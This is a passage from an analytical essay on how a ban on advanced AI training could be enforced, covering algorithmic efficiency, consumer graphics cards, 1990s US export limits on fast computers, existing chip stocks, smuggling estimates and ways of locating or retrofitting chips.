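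If the finding holds, it helps a ban in two ways. A cap on the size of training runs would end the progress that comes from using known ideas at ever larger scale. And g would be lower for the owner of a gaming card, whose training run is small, than for a company with a data center.

Small-scale experiments support a low g for small machines. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, which an RTX 5090 could perform in about a day and a half. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold, or a factor of slightly less than 2 a year. With a g of 2, it would take 8.6 years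 instead of 5.4 before the gaming card could finish its run in one year. However, the experiments leave out post-training, and the public recipes may lag behind what companies use.

The importance of data poses a different problem for enforcement. If much of the progress came from people who clean and select text, a law against research on better algorithms would miss it, since many of them do this work for legitimate reasons. Once someone publishes a better collection of text, anyone can copy it. Patel and Han caution that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too.

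### Faster progress in 2026

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the historical rate may be out of date. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released figures on the pretraining loss of the company's models, measured on OpenAI's own code. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

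Loss falls when a company spends more compute as well as when its methods improve, so a sevenfold increase in this slope does not mean that g is seven times as high. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once, on much larger runs. On this account, part of the jump is a one-time correction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, which pretraining loss does not measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), makes the same point about reinforcement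 learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers.

The new figures are a reason to doubt that 3 is still the right value for companies at the frontier, but they don't provide a replacement. They also describe a company with enormous clusters, which a ban would take away.

### Running a finished model

People who download a finished model don't need to train one. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about 7 months on a test of graduate-level science questions and about 12 months in a ranking based on users' votes. Small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

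The card's memory limits the size of the models it can run. Epoch AI assumed that users compress the weights to about half a byte each, and it set aside almost 9 gigabytes for the conversation and other overhead. That leaves room for a model with about 40 billion weights. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answers needs much more working memory, which would reduce the limit to about 25 billion weights.

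Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Between January and late May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's combined index of test results. The gap grows to six months if catching up requires a strictly higher score. The real gap may be longer still, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best models. The largest open models take up around a terabyte, which would fill the memory of about thirty gaming cards. But sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold them, so the treaty would let people run these models without monitoring.

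A ban would probably lengthen these lags. Epoch AI attributes the short lag on gaming cards partly to distillation and partly to open-weight developers scaling up their training runs about as fast as their closed rivals. It estimates that several leading open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026 took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have forbidden all of them. Under an effective ban, the models people can run at home would improve only through training runs small enough to be legal, further work on existing weights, and better hardware.

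Running a model for longer can also substitute for some training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers once might take only 10^24 if it can reason longer or make many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they point to a gap in the law. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither limits the compute used to run a model. Barnett notes that the gap may matter less if dangerous use requires so much compute that only large, already monitored clusters can provide it.

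### How many owners the rules would reach

To keep the same margin of safety, a coalition would have to divide its hardware limit by g every year. If g is 3, a limit of sixteen H100s falls to one H100 after 2.5 years and to one RTX 5090 after 4 years. If g is 10, it reaches those levels after 1.2 and 1.9 years, and if g is 60, after about 0.7 and 1.1 years. American officials did the opposite in the 1990s, raising their export limits on fast computers as ordinary machines improved.

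As the limit falls, the price of the smallest regulated system drops from about $500,000 for sixteen H100s to about $40,000 for one and less than $2,500 for the gaming card. Companies, universities and cloud providers own most sixteen-H100 systems. Small firms and some individuals can afford a single H100, and owners of the gaming card include ordinary households.

The number of possible sites rises quickly as AI needs less compute. One million H100-equivalents outside the large data centers could form at most 62,500 clusters of sixteen, but they could also be a million single chips in separate places, or five million gaming cards. The actual number of owners would probably rise slowly at first, because relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI chip performance. It would then jump when the limit reached consumer cards, since manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics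 cards a year, though most are slower than the RTX 5090.

Inspection would also become very expensive relative to the hardware. If one visit cost $1,000, that would be 0.2% of the price of a sixteen-chip cluster but at least 40% of the price of a gaming card, and the inspector would have to come back. A government would then have strong reasons to replace visits with automatic controls on the device. Spreading training over many sites would further weaken any per-site limit.

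Barnett suggests slowing the spread of ownership by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent cloud compute instead. This could keep H100s in a small number of buildings, but it is poorly suited to gaming cards, which people buy for other reasons. Governments could instead try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on AI research for restraint to last more than a few months. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so late restrictions cannot bring the compute needed back up to its earlier level.

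### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Efficiency gains in training also help whoever has the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leader, can reach a higher capability with the compute they already have. After a tenfold improvement, a small group with 10^24 operations can train what used to take 10^25, while a leader with 10^26 can train what would have taken 10^27. The leader would therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare defenses before it spreads.

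How much this helps depends on who is enforcing the ban. A dominant state that exempts itself keeps the performance effect, and could use its better models to find cheats or defend against them. A treaty coalition that binds its own members gives up most of this advantage, because its members' models stop improving with scale at the threshold while the access effect still helps anyone who breaks the rules. Some capabilities may also be so destructive that a head start helps little.

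Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the leader's advantage would last in any case. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending starts at the same level and grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Both benefit equally from better methods and cheaper chips. The paper relates loss L to compute C by

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The first term shrinks as compute grows, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last. The second stays the same however much compute is used, because human text is partly unpredictable. With the paper's values, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the twentieth year the leader would be spending over $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy, so in practice the leader's growth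 would have to slow much earlier.

The timing is uncertain. Under an older formula relating loss to compute, the peak comes at about ten years instead of three. The gap also lasts longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row, because small differences in reliability compound. But for people who only want to run models, the paper predicts that the gap will close sooner. If running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times as large, which takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

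The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between cheap commercial models and the best ones had narrowed sharply on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They also compared models by size, the closest they could get to comparing training budgets. That comparison was inconclusive, and the gap there may even be growing. The OpenAI figures from 2026 also fit poorly with the theory, which predicts that the leader's loss will fall more and more slowly.

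Even if the theory is right, it applies better to bans on existing human skills than to bans on superintelligence. It concerns models that learn to imitate human text, and the gap between them closes because they all approach the same minimum error. A small developer might therefore eventually match the leader at explaining published virology, which would be a serious problem for a government trying to keep that skill from everyone. Superintelligence would have to go well beyond what human text contains, probably through reinforcement learning or data that models generate themselves, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument covers these methods.

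## American export limits on fast computers in the 1990s

The United States tried to maintain a performance threshold in the 1990s while ordinary computers were catching up with it. Exporters needed a license to sell computers above the threshold to many countries, because officials feared that the machines would help rivals design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. The government raised the threshold almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002.

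### How the limits worked

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to restrict exports of about ten of the fastest models. In 1991 they replaced this list of models with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware alone, chiefly how fast its processors carried out instructions and how long the numbers they handled were. A manufacturer could therefore rate a machine without running any program on it. But the rating ignored memory and took little account of the links between processors, so two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in what they could do.

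In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without a license. For tier 2, which included most of Latin America and much of Asia, exporters needed a license to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). For tier 3, about fifty countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, they needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. The exporter had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. According to *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, this was particularly hard in China without information that only the U.S. government had.

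Congress soon tightened the rules, after 17 American computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. From 1998, exporters had to give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and federal agencies had ten days to object. Officials also had to check each machine after delivery. The president could raise the notice threshold, but only after a wait of about six months.

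*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the limits through these years. The table lists them beside processor speeds from that report, Goodman and colleagues, GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. The limits from 1996 on are those for tier 3, and all figures are in MTOPS.

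| In force from | Civilian buyers | Military buyers | Ordinary machines around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | Some workstations above 195 by early 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 172 for a DEC Alpha workstation (1995) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | – |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | About 1,300 for a Pentium III desktop |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | – |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 for the fastest mass-market chip |
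| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 6,100 for a chip expected in late 2000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 6,500 for an Itanium server chip |
| 2004 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 6,000 to 12,000 for most new desktops |

After 1996, single desktop processors stayed well below the civilian limit, but they threatened to exceed the threshold for military sales and advance notices, which had stayed at 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) since 1996. The government raised the civilian limit mainly because of business servers, which combined four, eight or eventually 32 processors. The limit rose about fifteenfold between August 1999 and March 2002, while the speed of a single chip grew about fivefold.

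### A limit between two moving levels

Goodman and colleagues argued that export controls on computers make sense under three conditions. Some important military tasks must require fast computers, hostile countries must be capable of carrying out those tasks, and it must be possible to control the computers. Let U be the speed of the fastest computer that officials cannot keep from a determined buyer, and A the speed needed for the least demanding important task that still lies above U. A sensible limit T then satisfies

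U < T ≤ A

If T is below U, the government requires licenses for machines its rivals can get anyway. If T is above A, it lets them acquire a capability it could have withheld.

U rises as computers improve. The speed needed for a given task tends to fall, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, as in AI training. Export limits therefore eventually stop working for each task, although new and more demanding tasks may appear. The study recommended repeating the calculation at least once a year.

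The study estimated U from a computer's size, price and age, how many had been sold and through how many dealers, and whether owners could add processors themselves. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, as secondhand machines began to circulate. That put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and the study expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. One group of military tasks, including radar imaging and acoustic sensor development, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, including military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts, needed 10,000 or more. Many other weapons-research tasks needed less than 1,000, and the study considered it futile to try to stop a country's first nuclear weapon by controlling computers.

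GAO objected in 1998 that the study had no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. The study called them uncontrollable because it held that stopping leaks would cost too much, but it never estimated the cost. GAO also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without facing restrictions, since American firms dominated the market and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. This finding does not refute Goodman and colleagues, who were mostly concerned with American machines leaking through dealers and secondhand sales.

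### What happened when the levels crossed

If the study's forecast was right, U passed the lower group of tasks around 1997 and entered the higher group before 2000. A 1998 sequel by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It was becoming hard to find a task that was vital to security, likely to interest a hostile country, and dependent on computers that officials could still control.

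In August 2000, the government set the export limit at 28,000 MTOPS because it expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. At a Senate hearing that May, a GAO official had complained that the government was relaxing controls based on expected rather than actual sales (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000).

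Military uses had little influence on the decision. The 1998 sequel listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them above the previous civilian limit of 20,000. According to GAO, the president's report to Congress mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess what rivals could gain from any of them. The count of 172 may exaggerate the loss, since a program that ran on a fast computer might also have run on a slower one. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported around 1999 that the national security agencies had found no clear line separating militarily useful speeds from others. This made any particular limit hard to defend except by pointing to which computers were on sale.

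In 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing the limits to progress in computing. But the Defense Department refused automatic indexing in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, so each increase remained a political decision. In January 2001, President Clinton supported ending the controls on fast computers but kept them because the law required it. In 2003, the House narrowly voted against repealing that law.

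Officials also fell behind on inspections. McLoughlin and Fergusson report a backlog of about 700 inspections in January 2002, some of computers that had since become too slow to be worth controlling. The GAO official told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that inspections could confirm where a computer was, but that its owner could easily hide what it was doing.

### Clusters of cheap computers

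Even a perfectly chosen limit would have missed clusters of computers working together, because the MTOPS formula rated one machine at a time. Goodman and colleagues mostly left clusters out of their estimate of U, since the links between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside more tightly integrated machines. Still, they judged that clusters of uncontrollable computers could serve about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programs they examined, at some level of adequacy.

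By 1999 engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. GAO called the control system ineffective and did not think a higher limit would fix it. An advisory committee had examined three other ways to measure individual computers, but none solved the problem of clusters either.

Clusters were harder to use than their ratings suggested. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was more difficult than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Clusters also ran poorly on tasks that require processors to exchange data constantly. Some experts therefore proposed controlling the switches and cables that connect computers. Critics replied that other countries sold this equipment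 cheaply, and the industry thought only some of the most advanced networking products could be controlled. Large-scale AI training also depends on fast links, so a regulator who wanted to restrict those links would need to know whether they are still a specialized product.

The controls also encouraged at least one country to build its own machines. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the export conditions kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian institutes then built parallel computers from commercially available chips. In 1992 they presented the 64-processor Param 8600, and Param machines were later installed in Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom, among other countries.

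The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, approved adjusted peak performance as a replacement for MTOPS in December 2005. The new measure is a weighted count of the additions and multiplications a computer can perform each second on numbers at least 64 bits long. According to a copy of the American regulations on CustomsMobile, exporters still had to state this figure in some license applications in August 2026. The measure is a poor guide to AI performance because AI chips do most of their work with much shorter numbers.

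### The Power Mac G4

Apple used the export limits to advertise its Power Mac G4 desktop computer. At the 1999 launch, Steve Jobs announced that the government classified the G4 as a supercomputer and that Apple could not export it to more than 50 countries, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. A television commercial showed tanks surrounding the machine. The narration, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, called the G4 the first personal computer in history that the American government had "classified as a weapon" and described PCs with Pentium chips as "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats the weapon claim as fact.

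The actual rule was milder. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) took effect on August 3, shortly before Apple's launch. Exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer rated between 2,000 and 12,300 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country, and needed a license only if an agency objected. Sales of such computers to military buyers required a license. The revision also scheduled both the notice level and the military limit to rise to 6,500 MTOPS on January 23, 2000, so that increase was not a response to Apple's campaign.

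The rule came from the Commerce Department and covered goods with both civilian and military uses, so it did not make the G4 a weapon. The State Department regulated weapons exports. Earlier personal computers had also faced export controls. Until January 1985, companies needed Commerce Department approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country, including early IBM PCs.

The restriction still kept Apple from marketing the G4 in more than 50 countries until the change in January, according to an Associated Press report from May 2000 quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000). Giving notice of each sale is a small burden for a company that sells a few supercomputers, but it may be prohibitive for one that sells desktops through shops. The Bureau of Export Administration had already declared computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS uncontrollable, but exporters had to keep reporting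 sales of them for almost six months because of the waiting period Congress had imposed.

### How far the parallel goes

The limits applied only to exports. Americans could buy any computer on the market and connect as many as they could afford without permission. The episode therefore provides no evidence about whether a government could license computers in its own citizens' homes, or how those citizens would react. Several times, when ordinary machines became fast enough to fall under the limit, the American government raised it instead of restricting them. This counts against the idea that a performance limit must eventually cover ordinary machines.

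There was strong pressure to relax American export limits on fast computers in the 1990s. According to the Arms Control Association, the politicians who spoke up for the computer industry in 1999 included Christopher Cox, whose committee had just accused China of exploiting looser export rules to improve its nuclear weapons. Export controls can be relaxed and still serve a purpose if they preserve a lead, even when rivals keep getting faster machines. A coalition enforcing an AI ban might be unable to relax its limit in the same way, because raising it to a dangerous level would defeat the purpose of preventing superintelligence. It might even have to lower the limit as algorithms improved.

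The United States could also tolerate losing control of some computers because a weapons program needed other things too. According to GAO, the Energy Department found in 1998 that the value of fast computers to a nuclear program depended heavily on data from real tests. A country without such data could design only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were enough. Any weapons program also needed uranium or plutonium. If someone published the weights of a dangerous AI model, a person with enough computing power might need little else to run it.

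Having only a few manufacturers is also probably not enough to make chips controllable. Goodman and colleagues found that nearly all the microprocessors used in parallel computers in 1995 came from American companies or their foreign licensees. This concentration did little to help the government once those companies were selling huge numbers of chips through dealers around the world.

Nvidia's H100 would also be uncontrollable by several of the study's tests. It is small, it has sold in very large numbers, and its owner can link it to others. Sixteen cost about $500,000, roughly the price below which, according to the study, many universities and company departments would be able to buy a computer. But the study defined control by the burden that governments and companies would accept, and a government that feared superintelligence might accept a far greater burden than the Clinton administration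 did. It would also have tools that officials lacked in the 1990s, such as chips that can report their own location.

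## Chips already sold and the problem of adding controls later

Chips that can report their location help inspectors only if owners have them. A coalition that imposed an AI ban would have to deal with hardware that companies had bought over several years, much of it without such features. It would also have to deal with a far larger number of gaming cards, laptops and phones that nobody designed for inspection.

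### How much hardware exists and who has it

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. Computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

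Large American companies own most of the AI computing power already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70%, and that Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents. The five companies' share has risen from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. China's share is just over 5% based on its companies' known purchases, or about 10% based on customs records and Chinese production.

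This concentration favors a narrow ban, because inspectors who visited the sites of five companies would reach most of the world's AI chips. But the remaining 30% was about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Some of these chips belong to other large operators, such as xAI, but in principle they could fill 375,000 clusters of sixteen. Watching only the best-known AI developers would not be enough either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

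The totals come mainly from sales and financial reports, so they don't show where each chip is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of individual machines that covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity, though intelligence agencies presumably know more.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only specialized AI chips, not gaming graphics cards. Tens of millions of graphics cards are sold each year, so the total over the past five years is probably more than a hundred million, most of them fairly slow.

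AI chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. A coalition that controlled all new production could therefore wait for hidden chips to fail, but this would work only if it also slowed research. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, better methods would outpace the failures. For example, if a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s lost half its chips in five years, the other 500 could then do what would take about 120,000 H100s today.

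### Why a ban cannot cover new chips alone

If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, those sold by the end of 2025 will make up only about 6% of it by the end of 2028. A dominant state that wants only to stay ahead of its rivals therefore has good reason to concentrate on new chips rather than looking for old ones.

Under a treaty with a fixed limit, however, the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed in that format can perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, regardless of how many chips Google has installed since.

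Even a small share of unmonitored chips could support a large training run. According to *Introducing Plan A*, which proposes a deal between the United States and China, American auditors would be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, so the other 1.5% would be about 30,000. Running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, these could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in less than ten hours. A run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations, would take them about six and a half months. If 1.5% of the world's chips escaped monitoring, they could complete that run in less than three weeks.

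The missing chips matter less under Plan A than under the treaty, because Plan A lets legal AI development continue under a rising ceiling, so a secret project would have to overtake companies with far more compute. But the missing 1.5% would amount to more chips as the total stock grew.

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips can escape tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates. One started from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales. Publicly alleged cases alone come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

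The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. In one alleged smuggling case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's own catalog of the company's servers accounted for only about 86,000. Records like these can show that about 50,000 chips are missing, but not where they went.

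These figures overstate the problem for a treaty that includes China. The smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but Chinese law does not forbid selling them, and the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to. The United States would then have to trust that China had declared them all.

### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues propose eleven ways to find existing AI chips. The table treats two of these methods as one. For each method, it gives the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, at which Scher and colleagues expect it to be most useful to a country's own authorities.

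| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting by owners | 16 and above | Depends on honest owners |
| Sales records of chip and server makers | 1,000 and above | Lose track of chips after smuggling or informal resale |
| Inspections | 100 and above | Officials must first suspect a site |
| Paying owners to sell chips or move them to monitored sites | 16 to 100 | Voluntary |
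| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and above | Small sites look like other buildings |
| Electricity data | 10,000 and above, as partial help | Some factories use as much power |
| Interviews with builders, technicians and vendors | 100 and above | Foreign inspectors could do only spot checks |
| Location tracking through firmware | 16 to 100, as partial help | Owners can refuse the update |
| Stings and monitoring of the black market | 16 to 100 | Stings abroad would violate another country's sovereignty |
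| Whistleblowers | Any size, as partial help | Nobody may come forward |

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find because they usually have a big building, an electrical substation and a visible heat signature. Inspectors might still have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center. A single H100, however, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Sixteen of them, with cooling and other equipment, would use roughly as much as thirty homes, which is unremarkable for a commercial building.

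Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to begin on the first day at clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Authorities would reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years, and no one would register single chips. Most of the world's AI chips would come under monitoring early because they are in large clusters.

The long search for small clusters is a weakness. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but Scher and colleagues expect the work to take two years. By their figures, a cluster of nearly 100 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about four months, so a well-hidden cluster could finish its run more than a year and a half before the search was due to end.

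Secret state projects are an even harder problem, because foreign inspectors may never get into a military base, whereas police can search a company's warehouse. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect, and that even a government that had declared everything would struggle to prove it to its rivals. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips before the treaty comes into force, which would leave less time to hide them.

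The secondhand market would need rules too, because old server hardware often becomes cheap enough for hobbyists to run at home. Under the proposed treaty, a broken or surplus AI chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. Loose chips already in private hands would face much lighter rules. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent but would not have to register every sale.

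### What a retrofit can do

Changing the firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, is the cheapest way to add controls to chips already sold. Many modern AI chips already contain a protected area that could support location tracking. Because owners could decline the update, Scher and colleagues suggest bundling it with important security fixes. This would persuade most ordinary companies but would do little against someone with a hidden cluster that never connects to the internet. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security of current chips could withstand an attack by a state.

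Drawing on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, Scher and colleagues expect good on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be possible in months. Producing enough new chips with these controls might take about four more years. They think retrofitting old chips could take one to two years, but only if officials already know where the chips are, so officials would still need to search for them.

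Inspectors can also leave the chips as they are and put equipment around them. Tamper-proof cameras show whether anyone removes or rewires a server. Bandwidth limiters slow the connections between servers, which hinders large training runs much more than it hinders running a finished model. They have no effect on training a small model inside a single server. This equipment suits a data center with guards and a few entrances, but using it on a home computer would require a camera inside the home.

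Inspectors also need something to compare their observations with. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules that rival states might adopt, including one that would require developers to deposit with an independent body a cryptographic commitment to each saved version of a model. The commitment can later prove that a model is the one the developer declared, without revealing the weights, but it cannot prove that no undeclared model exists.

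Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The American government could require this under its power to take private property for public use if it paid compensation. Barnett suggests that if inspectors did not trust any of these methods, states could disconnect the chips and let rivals check that they had no power. This is far more reliable than a firmware update, but the chips could no longer be used for permitted AI.

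### Plan A and consumer devices

The retrofits above are for AI chips, which are mostly in data centers. Plan A would leave existing phones and laptops alone. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the Chinese government might barely manage to enlist that many machines, but not secretly.

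Plan A would consider two measures if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. The first is cap-and-trade, in which a government would set a total for ordinary chips and let manufacturers trade shares of it. This would raise the price of devices. The second is to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Manufacturers could sell the redesigned chips without limit, even while a cap applied to the old design. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s, though an economic boom driven by AI could make this happen sooner.

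A trigger based on production does not account for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a model as capable as today's best falls threefold a year, the share of devices needed will fall from 5 to 10% to about 0.2 to 0.4% after three years. If it falls tenfold a year, the share will fall to between 0.005 and 0.01%. Doubling the number of devices would halve the share, as would less than eight months of progress at the slower rate.

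Secrecy is also much easier to imagine at 0.2 to 0.4%, which is 12 to 24 million devices if the world has about six billion phones and computers. Criminals have controlled networks of comparable size. According to the US Justice Department, the 911 S5 network, which it broke up in 2024, had infected computers at more than 19 million internet addresses over several years. Those criminals used the machines to disguise their internet traffic, which is far easier than training AI. A hidden training program would slow the devices, drain their batteries and send large amounts of data over home connections, so owners or internet providers might well notice.

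Plan A partly addresses this because its ceiling on legal AI would rise over the years. By 2035, a model that matched the best of 2026 might be legal and unremarkable, and anyone using phones to exceed the ceiling would need much more than 0.4% of them. A treaty that forbade the same capabilities for decades would lack this margin. But Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, which would give everyone the more efficient methods.

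### How long it takes to replace what people own

Redesigned chips help enforce a ban only after people stop using the old ones. Microsoft's move to Windows 11 gives some idea of how long that can take. Windows 11, released in October 2021, required a security chip, the TPM 2.0, and a fairly recent processor. Microsoft offered the upgrade free to owners of suitable PCs and announced that free support for Windows 10 would end on October 14, 2025. On that date, four years after Windows 11's release, Windows 10 still accounted for about 40% of Windows use worldwide, according to the web analytics company StatCounter, which counts page views instead of machines.

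A month later, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, estimated that about 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but had not been upgraded, and that another 500 million were too old to run it. Microsoft also offered consumers another year of security updates for Windows 10, which reduced the pressure to replace working machines.

Most of these owners kept their old computers because they still worked or because they couldn't afford new ones, not to evade anything. A government could push harder than Microsoft did, for instance by fining owners of old devices or buying the devices back. But the people a ban most needs to reach, those who want to train forbidden AI, would keep their old machines on purpose. If a new chip design took as long to spread as Windows 11, a coalition that expected trouble in 2035 would have to introduce it by about 2030, and would still have many old devices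 to deal with.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms in April 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and the police bought the weapons back from owners until December. In a 2020 review, the Auditor-General counted about 61,000 newly banned guns that owners had handed in or modified. Estimates of how many existed ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, because the country had no register of most guns. Compliance could therefore have been nearly complete or as low as about a quarter.

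The coalition would know more about data-center chips than New Zealand knew about guns, since a few manufacturers have detailed sales records. It might know less about gaming cards, because shops sell them to anyone and owners resell them privately. A buyback can reduce gun deaths even if many people keep their weapons, and a partial buyback of graphics cards would likewise make large secret networks harder to assemble. But it would not help much once a single card was enough for a forbidden task.

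### Models people have already downloaded

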